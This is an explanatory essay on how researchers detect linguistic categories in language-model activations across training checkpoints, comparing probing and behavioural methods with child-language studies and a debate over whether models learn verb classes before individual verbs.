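# Inferring abstract categories from the internal representations of partly trained models

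## Categories, activations and training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. No one gives it a list of nouns or a definition of the verb, yet by the end of training such models pick the right verb form for a plural subject and continue *she gave the keys to the* with a person more readily than with a place. Linguists and interpretability researchers (people who study what neural networks compute internally) want to know when in training such classes of words appear, and what would count as evidence of them. For example, they want to know when a model has learned the category noun, and not just how to use individual words such as *dog*, *table* and *idea*.

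For common words in common sentences, it is impossible to tell from a model's predictions whether it has learned separate facts about each word or treats the word as a member of a category. A model with thousands of separate facts about *dog* and a model that treats *dog* as one noun among many will both predict *dog* after *the*, *dogs* after *two*, and *barks* after *dog*.

### Syntactic and semantic categories

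A category is a class of words or things that a learner treats alike in some respect. Linguists define syntactic categories by how words combine with other words. An English noun can follow *the*, usually has a plural, and can be the subject of a verb. *Table* and *idea* are both nouns because they can appear in the same positions in a sentence, even though they refer to very different things.

Some syntactic categories are much narrower. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) compares *to*-dative verbs such as *give*, *sell* and *grant*, which take a recipient after *to*, with verbs of motion such as *go*, *walk* and *flee*, which take a destination after it. The slot after *to* is syntactic, but what fills it depends on meaning, with people and institutions following *gave the money to the* and places following *walked to the*.

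A semantic category such as animal depends on what words refer to. *Wasp* and *hammer* are grammatically almost identical, so a model that learns only from text can separate them only by the words they appear with, such as *sting* and *die* for *wasp*.

A category is abstract if it covers its members even in contexts where the learner has never met them. Suppose the training text contains *grant* many times, and *to the family* often appears after *give* but never after *grant*. A learner with the class of *to*-dative verbs can still expect *to the family* after *grant*. An exemplar learner, which stores observed instances but does not represent the class, can draw only on the recipients that did occur with *grant* and on similar stored sentences. As Jian and Manning explain, some theories of child language hold that children generalise by analogy over stored examples, so a correct guess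 about a new combination does not by itself rule out a store of instances.

### From next-word prediction to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights, the network's stored numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a step and uses a large batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

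The model passes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. For each token in the input, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and the largest has 36 layers and vectors of 5,120. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 360 vectors in the largest model, or about 1.8 million numbers, none of which carries a label such as "noun". Activations differ with every input, even after training stops and the weights are fixed. A researcher trying to find the category noun in activations therefore looks for a regularity across many inputs, something that the vectors for *dog*, *table* and *idea* share and the vectors for *walk* and *green* lack.

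The choice of token affects what a researcher can infer. In models that predict the next word, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In *the dog*, the activation at *dog* can show whether the model treats *dog* as a noun, but the activation at *the* can only show whether the model predicts a noun next.

The simplest way to observe behaviour is to use a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one element, only one of which is grammatical. The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared *books* with *book* after *I love*, each followed by a full stop. Without the full stop the test would be unfair, because *I love book* could continue as *I love book clubs*. Late in training, the study's models favoured the correct forms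 by a factor of roughly 30 to 35.

### The public checkpoint series

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Anyone who loads it can run the model as it was then. The companies with the most powerful models don't disclose important details of their development, which Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) gave in *OLMo* as a reason for their own open release. Research on how categories arise therefore relies on a few series of smaller models.

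The research group EleutherAI and its partners trained every size of Pythia on the same data in the same order, and published tools that recover the exact text used at each step. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. BLOOM is a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration, whose model card, *BLOOM LM* (2022), lists the saved steps. At Stanford, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues trained five small and five medium models of the GPT-2 design. Models of the same size differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced them (Stanford CRFM, 2021), and the team's code documentation, Propulsion's *Mistral*, gives the checkpoint schedule.

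| Series | Models | When the developers saved a checkpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Step 0; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens). 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo, first version | 1 billion and 7 billion parameters | Every 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens). More than 500 | Groeneveld and colleagues |
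| BLOOM, a smaller model | About 1 billion parameters | Steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, then every 100,000 up to 600,000. Eight in all | BigScience |
| BLOOM, the large model | 176 billion parameters | Every 5,000 steps up to 90,000, then 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000 | BigScience |
| Stanford GPT-2 runs | Five of 124 million and five of 355 million parameters | Every 10 steps up to 100, every 50 up to 2,000, every 100 up to 20,000, every 1,000 up to 400,000. About 600 per model | Propulsion |

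These schedules limit what a study can find, because models learn basic grammar very early in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on subject-verb agreement. The model scored near chance (about 50%) after 128 million tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. This rise spans a little over 1% of training, and Pythia has six checkpoints in that span, at steps 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Checkpoints saved every 4 billion tokens would miss nearly all of the rise.

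Even the closely spaced checkpoints in the GPT-2 series limit how precisely changes can be timed. Jian and Manning found that the model began to separate *to*-dative verbs from motion verbs 50 steps before it began to separate individual verbs within either class. Checkpoints in that part of training are 50 steps apart, so the lead is exactly one checkpoint interval.

Newer model series are not always better for this purpose. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters comes after about 1 billion of the roughly 4 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations emerges with their formal linguistic competence* (2026). Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not observe the start of morphological learning (the learning of word forms such as plurals and tenses) in OLMo 3 because the developers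 had released no checkpoints from that period. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and the LLM360 models Amber and Crystal at checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is close enough to track skills that develop slowly but far too coarse to show when nouns first appear.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, studied MultiBERTs, a set of models that predict masked words rather than the next word. The first public checkpoint after the random start was at step 20,000, when performance on many tasks had already levelled off. The team therefore repeated the early training, saving 29 extra checkpoints for each of five seeds, and found that performance improved most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 2-million-step run.

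### Probes, features and interventions

Researchers often study activations using probes, features and interventions. A probe is a small classifier or linear map trained to predict a label, such as "noun", from activations. It needs labelled examples, so the researcher must choose the category beforehand. Features come from methods that don't need these labels. Such methods rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a feature is one of those directions together with the inputs that activate it. The researcher inspects these inputs afterwards and tries to name the feature. In the Pythia model after 4 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature that responds to plural nouns for humans, such as *people*, *students* and *bloggers*. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model is running and measures how the model's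 behaviour changes. If setting the plural-noun feature to zero shrinks the model's preference for *are* over *is* after *students*, the feature contributed to that preference.

### Decodable, used, extended to new members

When researchers write that a model "has" or "has learned" a category, they often mean one of three things, each of which can be true without the others. The category may be decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations, whether or not anything in the model depends on it. The model may use the category, so that changing the relevant part of the activation would change its predictions. Or the model may extend the category to new members, which can be words it has rarely encountered in training or familiar words in new contexts.

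Probes can decode a category that a model doesn't use. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested probes on untrained models with random weights, which can't be using nouns for anything, and the probes still scored above 60% on parts of speech (on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). Their explanation is that even a random network gives each word its own persistent vector, so a probe can memorise which vectors belong to which label. The knowledge of nouns is then in the probe and the labels, and the network supplies only a consistent vector for each word.

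It is harder to spot when a model uses a class without extending it to new words. Bayazit and colleagues estimated that a feature for the word piece *-ans*, as in *vans*, was among those that mattered most for agreement in Pythia after 1 billion tokens. A class of words with that ending includes some plurals and helps a model choose plural verbs, but it is not the category plural. Intervening on the feature could damage agreement without showing how the model would treat *tables*. That requires testing other plurals, preferably rare ones.

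A model can also extend a category when a probe finds nothing, since the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or the model may encode the category in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. Jian and Manning's evidence is behavioural. They compared predictions across verbs and checkpoints, and left the change in internal representations behind those predictions to later work. Their results bear on whether GPT-2 treats verbs as a class, but do not show whether its activations contain a "*to*-dative" direction.

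### Why partly trained models are harder to study

A researcher studying a finished model usually starts from something the model does correctly. If the model gets agreement right, something in it must track number, and the researcher tries to find out what. A partly trained model doesn't provide this starting point. The category may be absent, it may cover frequent nouns but not rare ones, or it may differ from the one a linguist would define. Bayazit and colleagues found an early feature for *man* that usually responded to the singular noun but sometimes also to the same letters in *manned aircraft*. A probe with the labels "noun" and "not noun" would never reveal such a grouping, because it can only score the category the researcher chose in advance.

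Partly trained models also lack mature behaviour to check against. Early checkpoints can hardly follow a prompt, so when Shirin Abkenar and colleagues wanted models to produce sets of unrelated words, they had to supply the words and compare probabilities instead. Errors are also less informative. If an early model prefers *the dogs is* to *the dogs are*, it may lack the category plural, it may have that category but not distinguish *is* from *are*, or it may have both distinctions but not connect them. Correct answers can mislead too, because a model that has learned only that *is* is more common than *are* will get every singular sentence right.

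One solution is to use the finished model as the standard. To measure word meaning, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared each word's vector at every checkpoint with its vector at the end of training. For Pythia, the similarity began to climb well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion, whereas the preference for correct word forms began to grow before 100 million. They conclude that models acquire word forms before meaning. But only the measure of meaning is defined by the final checkpoint, so it must reach its maximum there, whatever happened earlier. An early grouping that was useful to the model but lay in a different direction would not count as meaning. The end of training is also a somewhat arbitrary standard. In the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues found that accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the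 activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

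## Inferring categories from what a learner produces

A young child is also a partly trained learner, but psychologists have no list of the child's activations, so they have to infer categories from what the child says. They mainly give the child an invented word and see how the child uses it, or count which words the child combines in recorded speech. Researchers who study language models have inherited both methods and the disagreements about them.

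### Invented words

A child who says *witches* may have memorised the word. Berko argued in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) that *gutches* is better evidence, because no child has heard it before. A child who produces it must have some general way of forming plurals.

She made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and drew a picture for each. In the best-known item, she showed the child a bird-like animal and called it a wug. Then she showed two of them and said "There are two ...", leaving the child to finish the sentence. She tested preschoolers aged four and five, 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven, and twelve adults, whose answers set the standard for a correct response.

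Of the preschoolers, 76% gave the right plural for *wug*, but only 28% did for *gutch*. Among the first-graders, the figures were 97% and 38%. English adds a whole syllable to form the plural of words that end in sounds like *ch*, *s* and *z*, and most of the children did not apply this pattern to new words. They did use it in words they knew. Among the first-graders, 99% got *glasses* right, but only 39% got *tasses* right. The same child could therefore apply a general pattern to most nouns and rely on memorised plurals for the rest, a difference that a yes-or-no answer to whether the child "has the plural" would miss.

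The test rules out memory of the particular word, since *wug* is invented, but it doesn't rule out analogy. A child who has stored *bugs*, *rugs* and *mugs* could produce *wugs* because *wug* sounds like them, without representing the class of nouns at all. Berko concluded that a child who passes has internalised a working system of plural endings. This goes somewhat further than the answers, which show that the child extends a pattern to new words but not how the child does it.

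### The dispute over *a* and *the*

In 1993, Tomasello and Olguin found that children between 20 and 26 months could reuse invented object names in new contexts. Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech* that this doesn't settle how far a noun category guides everyday speech. Children who can use an invented word when an adult prompts them may still rely on memorised phrases in ordinary conversation, so most research on the question has used recordings.

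Much of this work concerns the determiner, the category that contains *a* and *the*. An adult who hears *a blicket* knows that *the blicket* is also grammatical. Children use determiners early and almost always correctly. Generativists take this as a sign that adult-like categories guide children's speech from the start. Constructivists hold that children begin with memorised phrases such as *the dog* and *a minute*, and only gradually generalise from them.

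Pine and Lieven (1997) proposed a measure called the overlap score in *Slot and frame patterns and the development of the determiner category*. Of all the nouns a child used with either *a* or *the*, it is the proportion the child used with both. A child with a determiner category should switch freely between the two, whereas a child with a stock of phrases should use most nouns with only one. As Meylan and colleagues recount, early studies found that young children used comparatively few nouns with both, which seemed to support the constructivists.

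The trouble is that low overlap is what one should expect from anybody in a short recording. Suppose a speaker has the category and uses every noun with *the* two-thirds of the time and with *a* one-third of the time. If a noun occurs *n* times in the recording, the probability that it occurs with both is

1 − (2/3)^*n* − (1/3)^*n*

This is 0 for a noun that occurs once, however good the speaker's grammar, 0.44 for a noun that occurs twice, and 0.98 for one that occurs ten times. Most nouns in any sample of speech are rare because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which a few words occur very often and most occur only a few times.

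If a recording contains 100 different nouns, of which 60 occur once, 20 twice, 10 three times and 10 ten times, the expected overlap is 25%. If the recording were twice as long and every noun occurred twice as often, the expected overlap would be 62%, even though the speaker had not changed. A longer recording would also bring in new rare nouns, which would lower the figure. An overlap score cannot be interpreted until the researcher has calculated the overlap expected by chance for a sample of that size and composition.

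Yang (2013) did this calculation with a model that, according to Meylan and colleagues, gave all nouns the same preference for *a* or *the* and predicted the overlap scores of six children well. In *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) compared children with their caregivers, controlling for sample size and for the range of nouns each used. They rejected the hypothesis that the children were fully productive. The two studies used similar recordings but reached opposite conclusions.

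Yang's result is weaker evidence for a category than it may seem, because the overlap score can't distinguish a child who generalises from one who repeats many phrases they have heard. A child who hears *the dog* and *a dog* at different times can repeat both without connecting them, and this child's overlap will also rise with time. Parents who have the category produce speech with the overlap that chance predicts, so a child who copies their phrases will come close to the same figure.

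Meylan and colleagues tried to separate the two by including the parents' speech in the calculation. Their statistical model treats each noun as a weighted coin that comes up *the* or *a*. One parameter measures how closely the child's use of each noun follows what the child heard for that noun. Another, ν, measures how much the child applies a common pattern to all nouns. When ν is low, a noun's weight depends only on the child's experience with it, so many nouns occur almost exclusively with *a* or with *the*. A high ν gives all nouns similar weights. The analysis also gives an uncertainty range for each estimate, but for many of the older recordings this range was too wide to support a conclusion.

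The team analysed recordings of 26 children from public archives, plus the Speechome corpus, which covers nearly 70% of one child's waking hours from 9 to 25 months of age. Speechome contains about 4,300 phrases in which the child used *a* or *the* with a noun, and about 196,300 from caregivers. The child's ν was very low at first and began to rise rapidly at around 24 months. Several of the other children showed a similar increase.

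If this is right, both camps were partly wrong, because the child lacked the category at first but developed it within a few months of their first word combinations, before the age at which many of the older recordings begin. Still, the detailed timing comes from an exploratory analysis of one child, and Meylan and colleagues call for denser recordings.

### From samples of speech to complete predictions

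Much of this uncertainty disappears with a language model. A researcher can read the probabilities of *a dog* and *the dog* directly from the model instead of waiting for it to produce them. The researcher also has the training text, whereas Meylan and colleagues had to estimate the parents' unrecorded speech.

Some early work on neural networks nevertheless studied them as researchers study children, through what they produce. In *Recurrent babbling*, Pannitto and Herbelot (2020) trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on about 3 million words of speech to children, which it read one character at a time. Every five passes through the data, they had it generate text and looked at which phrases occurred in which contexts. The similarity between the contexts of *a minute* and those of the general pattern *a* plus any noun fell from 0.71 at the first of these stages to 0.34 at the last. Pannitto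 and Herbelot interpreted this as a sign of abstraction, because the general pattern had become partly independent of one of its most stereotyped examples.

But in the training text the similarity was 0.28. The network's output had moved towards the statistics of its input, which could also happen if the network were memorising more phrases. The noun labels came not from the network but from a parser, a program that assigns grammatical labels, which was applied afterwards. The parser had learned its categories from other text, and Pannitto and Herbelot acknowledge that it was projecting them onto the network's output.

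### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning used the model's probabilities directly, and looked at the order of events in training to choose between two accounts of how children learn. On the abstraction-first account, children connect what they hear to general features of language early on, and use these to learn individual words. Supporters point to mistakes such as *you can't happy me*, in which a child applies a general pattern to a word that doesn't allow it. On the exemplar-first account, children store phrases first and learn general patterns later. Its supporters point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence structures they have heard it with.

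The two accounts predict different orders of learning. If abstraction comes first, a model should treat *give* and *sell* differently from *go* and *walk* before it learns what distinguishes *give* from *sell*. If exemplars come first, the model should learn the peculiarities of individual verbs before it learns the classes.

To find out, Jian and Manning examined 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, the 12-layer model in the Stanford series. They used four classes of verbs:

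| Class | Examples | Verbs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to*-dative | *give, sell, grant* | 35 | 1,841 |
| Motion | *go, walk, flee* | 36 | 1,942 |
| Reciprocal | *speak, meet, talk* | 16 | 465 |
| *spray-load* | *spray, load, smear* | 16 | 404 |

The sentences came from Wikipedia articles. Jian and Manning cut each one off just before the noun of interest, as in *Toby accordingly goes to the*, and recorded the probability of every possible next token. They averaged these probabilities over all the sentences with the same verb to get one distribution per verb at each checkpoint. They compared *to*-dative verbs only with motion verbs, which also take *to*, and reciprocal verbs only with *spray-load* verbs, which also take *with*. Otherwise the preposition alone could have produced a difference.

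They measured how far apart two verbs were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q*:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the probabilities *p* in the distribution. If *P* and *Q* are identical, mixing them changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If they have no words in common, the mixture is more spread out than either, and the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

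With this measure, the researcher doesn't have to list in advance which nouns count as recipients or destinations. The divergence also can't fall below 0, so any lasting rise means that the model has begun to distinguish the two verbs in some way. Accuracy scores are harder to interpret because they can dip before they improve.

Jian and Manning built an item test and a class test from these divergences. The item test takes the average divergence between a verb and the other verbs of its class. If this average rises, the model has learned something specific to single verbs. The class test gives the percentage of verbs whose divergences from verbs of the other class tend to be larger than those from verbs of their own class. A verb passes if the difference is significant at the 0.001 level on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the values rather than their size.

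The class difference appeared before the item differences only for *to*-dative and motion verbs, where it led by 50 steps, or one checkpoint. For reciprocal and *spray-load* verbs, the two appeared at the same time, so individual verbs never diverged before their classes did. The divergence between *to*-dative and motion verbs peaked at step 3,000, and the divergence between the other two classes peaked at step 1,000, while verbs of the same class kept diverging from one another until the end of training. Two more runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

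Jian and Manning also followed four nouns that the fully trained model strongly expects: *public* and *family* after *to*-dative verbs, and *airport* and *scene* after motion verbs. They checked whether each noun's probability rose and fell together across verbs. It moved together for longer across verbs that typically take the noun than across verbs from different classes, so at first the model was adjusting *family* for *give* and *sell* together.

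### Transitive verbs and relative clauses

A second experiment tested whether the same pattern held for syntax. One part compared transitive verbs, which need an object (*The truck hadn't astounded*), with intransitive verbs, which don't (*The truck hadn't fallen*). The other part used relative clauses. No noun should follow *The person that they sold the land to*, because *the person* already serves as the object of *to*, but a noun is still missing after *The person thinks that they sold the land to*.

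In each case, Jian and Manning found differences between classes as soon as they found any differences. The three kinds of knowledge appeared in the same order in every run. Transitivity came before step 100, the verb classes of the first experiment after step 100, and relative clauses mostly around or after step 1,000. Jian and Manning take these separate stages as support for the abstraction-first account, though they concede that the order might reflect how common each construction is.

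The model didn't learn relative clauses for all verbs at the same time. The typical reciprocal verb showed a change at step 950 and the typical *to*-dative verb only at step 1,900, so what the model first learned was narrower than the category a linguist would define.

The class test also gave a false alarm very early in training, when it seemed to show that the model distinguished sentences with relative clauses from those without. Jian and Manning traced this to the word *thinks*, which occurred in every sentence of one group and none of the other. When they used *thinks* alternately with *believes*, *knows* and other verbs, the early difference largely disappeared.

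### The count-based baseline

Jian and Manning built an exemplar learner from simple counts to rule out the possibility that any learner would separate the classes first on this text. For each verb, the learner recorded which words occurred in the ten tokens after the verb in GPT-2's training text, leaving out words such as *the*. They used the amount of text it had processed in place of the training step.

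To turn counts into probabilities, they added a constant *k* = 0.5 to every count. This standard technique, called smoothing, prevents words the learner has not yet seen from having zero probability.

The counts behaved differently from GPT-2. At first, *to*-dative verbs moved apart from one another, because each had occurred with only a few words, which differed by chance. As the data accumulated and the verbs began to share more of these words, they moved closer together again, and the classes separated only after that. In GPT-2 the divergences only rose. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 doesn't learn as an exemplar learner would.

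The comparison shows only that one exemplar learner, with one value of *k*, differs from GPT-2, which may not be true of exemplar learners in general.

### Memorisers that separate classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026) with simulations of two learners that have no categories. Both are pure memorisers that estimate each verb's distribution only from that verb's own occurrences, so nothing they learn about *sell* affects *give*.

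The simulated language has 1,000 words and two verb classes, one with 35 verbs and the other with 36. Each verb prefers 50 words. In one version of the language, all verbs share 10 of these, verbs in the same class share another 25, and the remaining 15 are more or less unique to each verb. Because the classes are already present in the data, a learner that copies each verb's distribution will reproduce the classes without representing them.

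The Zero-Sensitivity Learner starts by giving every word the same probability and moves in a straight line towards each verb's true distribution:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution

Here α is the amount of learning completed, from 0 to 1. No single observation can disrupt this learner's progress. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran it 5,400 times, on 108 versions of the language with 50 random seeds each. The class difference appeared first in 85% of runs and item differences in 12%. In the other 3%, the simulation didn't detect both. The exceptions were mostly in languages where members of a class shared little that distinguished them from other classes.

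The Variable-Sensitivity Learner counts words, as Jian and Manning's baseline does. After *n* observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as

(count + *k*) / (*n* + 1,000*k*)

The constant *k* determines how much a single observation matters. Suppose the learner has seen *give* once, followed by *family*, and *sell* once, followed by *public*. With *k* = 0.001, the probability of *family* after *give* rises to 0.50, and the divergence between the two verbs is 0.34. With *k* = 1, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.002, and the divergence is about 0.0002. The learner is a memoriser in both cases, but with a small *k*, one chance pairing strongly affects what it predicts after the verb.

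The order of onsets followed *k*:

| *k* | Class difference first | Item differences first | Both at once | Not both detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

Changing one number makes a learner that appears to learn exemplars first appear to learn abstractions first, though it has no abstractions in either case. Houghton and Kapatsinski conclude that this apparent order shows how sensitive a learner is to single observations and can't show whether it has categories.

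### Why the class test fires first

An onset is the training step at which something counts as present under a stated rule, and the simulations used a different kind of rule for each test. The class difference counted as present once at least 10% of verbs passed the Mann-Whitney test. Item differences counted as present once the average divergence within the classes stayed above 0.01 for three consecutive measurements. The class rule depends only on which divergences are larger, while the item rule requires a divergence of a certain size.

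Take a language with only two possible next words, *family* and *airport*. In the finished learner, suppose their probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) after *give*, (0.7, 0.3) after *sell* and (0.2, 0.8) after *go*. The divergence between *give* and *sell* is 0.007, which is below the threshold, and that between *give* and *go* is 0.19. If the learner approaches these values in a straight line, as the Zero-Sensitivity Learner does, the divergences grow like this:

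| Learning completed | *give* and *sell* | *give* and *go* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00005 | 0.0018 |
| 30% | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 0.19 |

At 10%, both divergences are tiny, but one is already 36 times the other. With several dozen verbs like these, a test based on ranks would find two classes. The item rule would detect nothing at 10% or later, even though the learner has distinguished *give* from *sell* since the beginning. The rules assign different dates to differences that started at the same time.

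Small changes to the thresholds didn't change whether the class difference or the item differences came first in the two cases Houghton and Kapatsinski tested. They tried 25 combinations of thresholds, including an item threshold of 0.001, on one case in which the class difference came first and one in which item differences did.

### Does the objection apply to GPT-2?

Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that Jian and Manning identified the onsets in their first experiment by looking at the curves, not by applying the thresholds used in the simulations. The 0.01 threshold comes from the second experiment, where Jian and Manning used it to date the changes in relative clauses. This weakens the match between the two studies but doesn't remove the problem. A person can see a curve leave zero only once it has risen far enough, and the class test still works when the rise is too small to see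 on a plot.

The count-based baseline clearly showed item differences first, even though it used *k* = 0.5, a value at which the simulated learner showed them first only half the time. One reason may be that real verbs differ greatly in frequency. When Houghton and Kapatsinski gave their simulated verbs unequal frequencies, item differences still came first in most runs at *k* = 1, and this didn't change until *k* was between 3 and 5. That fits the baseline's behaviour, but the values don't carry over directly, because the effect of *k* also depends on the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50 times larger in GPT-2.

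More importantly, Houghton and Kapatsinski used invented distributions with two classes, not GPT-2, and they say that transformers (the type of network GPT-2 is) may still be abstraction-first learners. They did check one assumption, that the learner begins with no class difference, on a small transformer trained on 100 million words. It held, because at the first checkpoint verbs of the same class were as far apart as verbs of different classes.

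Houghton and Kapatsinski write that they couldn't calibrate their thresholds against GPT-2's training because the intermediate checkpoints aren't public, so GPT-2's place on the scale of sensitivity is unknown. Jian and Manning describe the same checkpoints as freely available for download. If they are, someone could apply the simulation's rules to GPT-2 and check whether the 50-step lead remains. Even if it does, that would be compatible with a memoriser that has a high *k*. Jian and Manning don't appear to have published an answer yet.

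The simulations also cover less than the original study. The clearest gap is relative clauses, where the same verb has to behave differently in two kinds of sentence. A memoriser that stores one distribution per verb can't do this. It would need to store something about the whole sentence, and nobody has shown in what order the differences would then appear.

### Whether class and item knowledge are separable

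Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether it makes sense to ask which kind of knowledge comes first. A network uses the same weights to make predictions for all verbs, rather than storing classes separately from facts about individual verbs. The distribution after *give* is distinctive partly because people and institutions are likely there, and *give* shares this property with *sell*. A model that learns what follows *give* therefore learns much of what makes it a *to*-dative verb. On this view, the class test and the item test measure two aspects of the same knowledge, and there may be no fact about which aspect the model acquired first.

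This objection also affects Houghton and Kapatsinski's own position. To explain why GPT-2 might resemble a memoriser with a high *k*, they cite work by Kapatsinski that found that transformers balance what they have observed for an item against the average for its class. This would dampen accidents, as a high *k* does. But a learner that uses class averages lets *sell* influence *give*, which their memorisers can't do. Houghton and Kapatsinski reply that such pooling may result from similar words sharing weights, without any explicit encoding of the class. Whether that counts as an abstraction depends on the definition, and a definition that requires a separate entry for the class would exclude most of what neural networks do.

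We can contrast the learners without assuming separate stores. In a pure memoriser, a thousand more sentences with *sell* don't change the predictions for *give*. In GPT-2 they almost certainly do, because every training step changes weights that all verbs use. In a learner with categories, this influence follows the boundaries of the class, so a new fact about *sell* carries over to *give* and *grant* more than to *go*. Onset order doesn't measure this, because a memoriser and a learner with categories can both end up with the right distributions after training on the same text. Berko's test comes closer, because a child who has never heard *wug* can only answer from experience with other words. Researchers have since given models invented words for the same reason.

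## When the definition of a category decides the test for it

Berko's invented words made a good test because the children had never heard the answers. Many tests of language models lack this property. If a researcher defines a category by a pattern in English text, then looks for that pattern in the predictions of a model trained to predict English text, the model is almost certain to pass.

The defining criterion is the property a researcher uses to decide what belongs to a category. The detection test is the measurement the researcher uses to conclude that a learner has the category. A detection test is circular when a positive result follows from the defining criterion together with facts that hold whether or not the learner has the category.

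### Nouns as words that follow *the*

Suppose a researcher defines nouns as words that follow *the*. They collect the words that often follow *the* in the training text, such as *dog*, *table* and *idea*, and find that the model gives these words a much higher probability after *the* than it gives *of* or *walks*. They conclude that the model has the category noun.

But the definition picks out the words that are frequent after *the*, and training pushes any model towards the frequencies of its text. The result follows from these two facts alone. A table that records how often each word followed each other word would pass the test too, although it doesn't treat *dog* and *table* alike in any respect. The definition also admits *huge* and *main*, so the test would wrongly count these adjectives as nouns.

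The value of a positive result depends on a ratio:

P(positive result | the learner has the category) / P(positive result | it does not)

In a fully circular test, learners pass equally often whether or not they have the category, so the result shouldn't change anyone's confidence that a learner has it. Most tests are only partly circular. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that a learner has the category, and the learner passes. If learners with the category pass 99% of the time and learners without it pass 90% of the time, the researcher's confidence should rise to 52%. If the rates are 90% and 5%, it should rise to 95%.

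In one non-circular test, the researcher invents two words, *blap* and *wep*, and trains a checkpoint a little further on a few sentences with each. *Blap* appears only after *the* and at the end of a sentence, as in *She looked at the blap*. *Wep* appears only after words like *can*, as in *They can wep*. The training sentences never include the plural *blaps* or show which verb form follows *blap*. The researcher then starts new sentences with *Blaps* and with *Weps*, and compares the probabilities of *are* and *is*. If the model has connected the position after *the* with other properties of English nouns, the probability of *are* relative to *is* should be higher after *Blaps* than after *Weps*.

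The definition does not force this outcome. *Huge* also follows *the*, but it has no plural and no verb agrees with it. The table of word pairs fails because it has no entry for *blaps*. We need the comparison with *weps* because a model might expect *are* after any unfamiliar word in *-s*. A second run with the two words swapped would show whether *blap* is just spelled more like a noun. A pass would mean that something the model learned from other words carries over to *blap*, but it would not show how.

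### How circularity gets into studies of models

Few researchers would run the test with *the* itself, but less obvious versions are common. The verb classes in Jian and Manning's study, for example, differ by definition in what follows the verb, so any learner that matches the frequencies of English will eventually distinguish them. The study's argument therefore had to rely on the order in which the differences appeared, which the definition doesn't determine.

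Test sentences can also indicate the class, as *thinks* did in Jian and Manning's relative clauses. When Houghton and Kapatsinski tested a small transformer, they avoided this by putting all 71 dative and motion verbs into the same frame, *They ... to the*.

With probes, the problem lies in the labels. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, summarises the usual argument that a layer encodes parts of speech if a classifier can recover them from it. But a model might separate words for people, words for things and everything else, and have no grouping that covers the first two. A probe trained on the labels "noun" and "not noun" could merge those two groups and score well, and the researcher would then report a category that the model doesn't have.

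In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that most research had gone into formal syntax, such as parts of speech and agreement, which existing language-processing tools handle relatively easily, especially in English. The categories that researchers have found in models therefore depend partly on which ones someone had already annotated. By their count, only 19% of studies used methods that intervene on the model.

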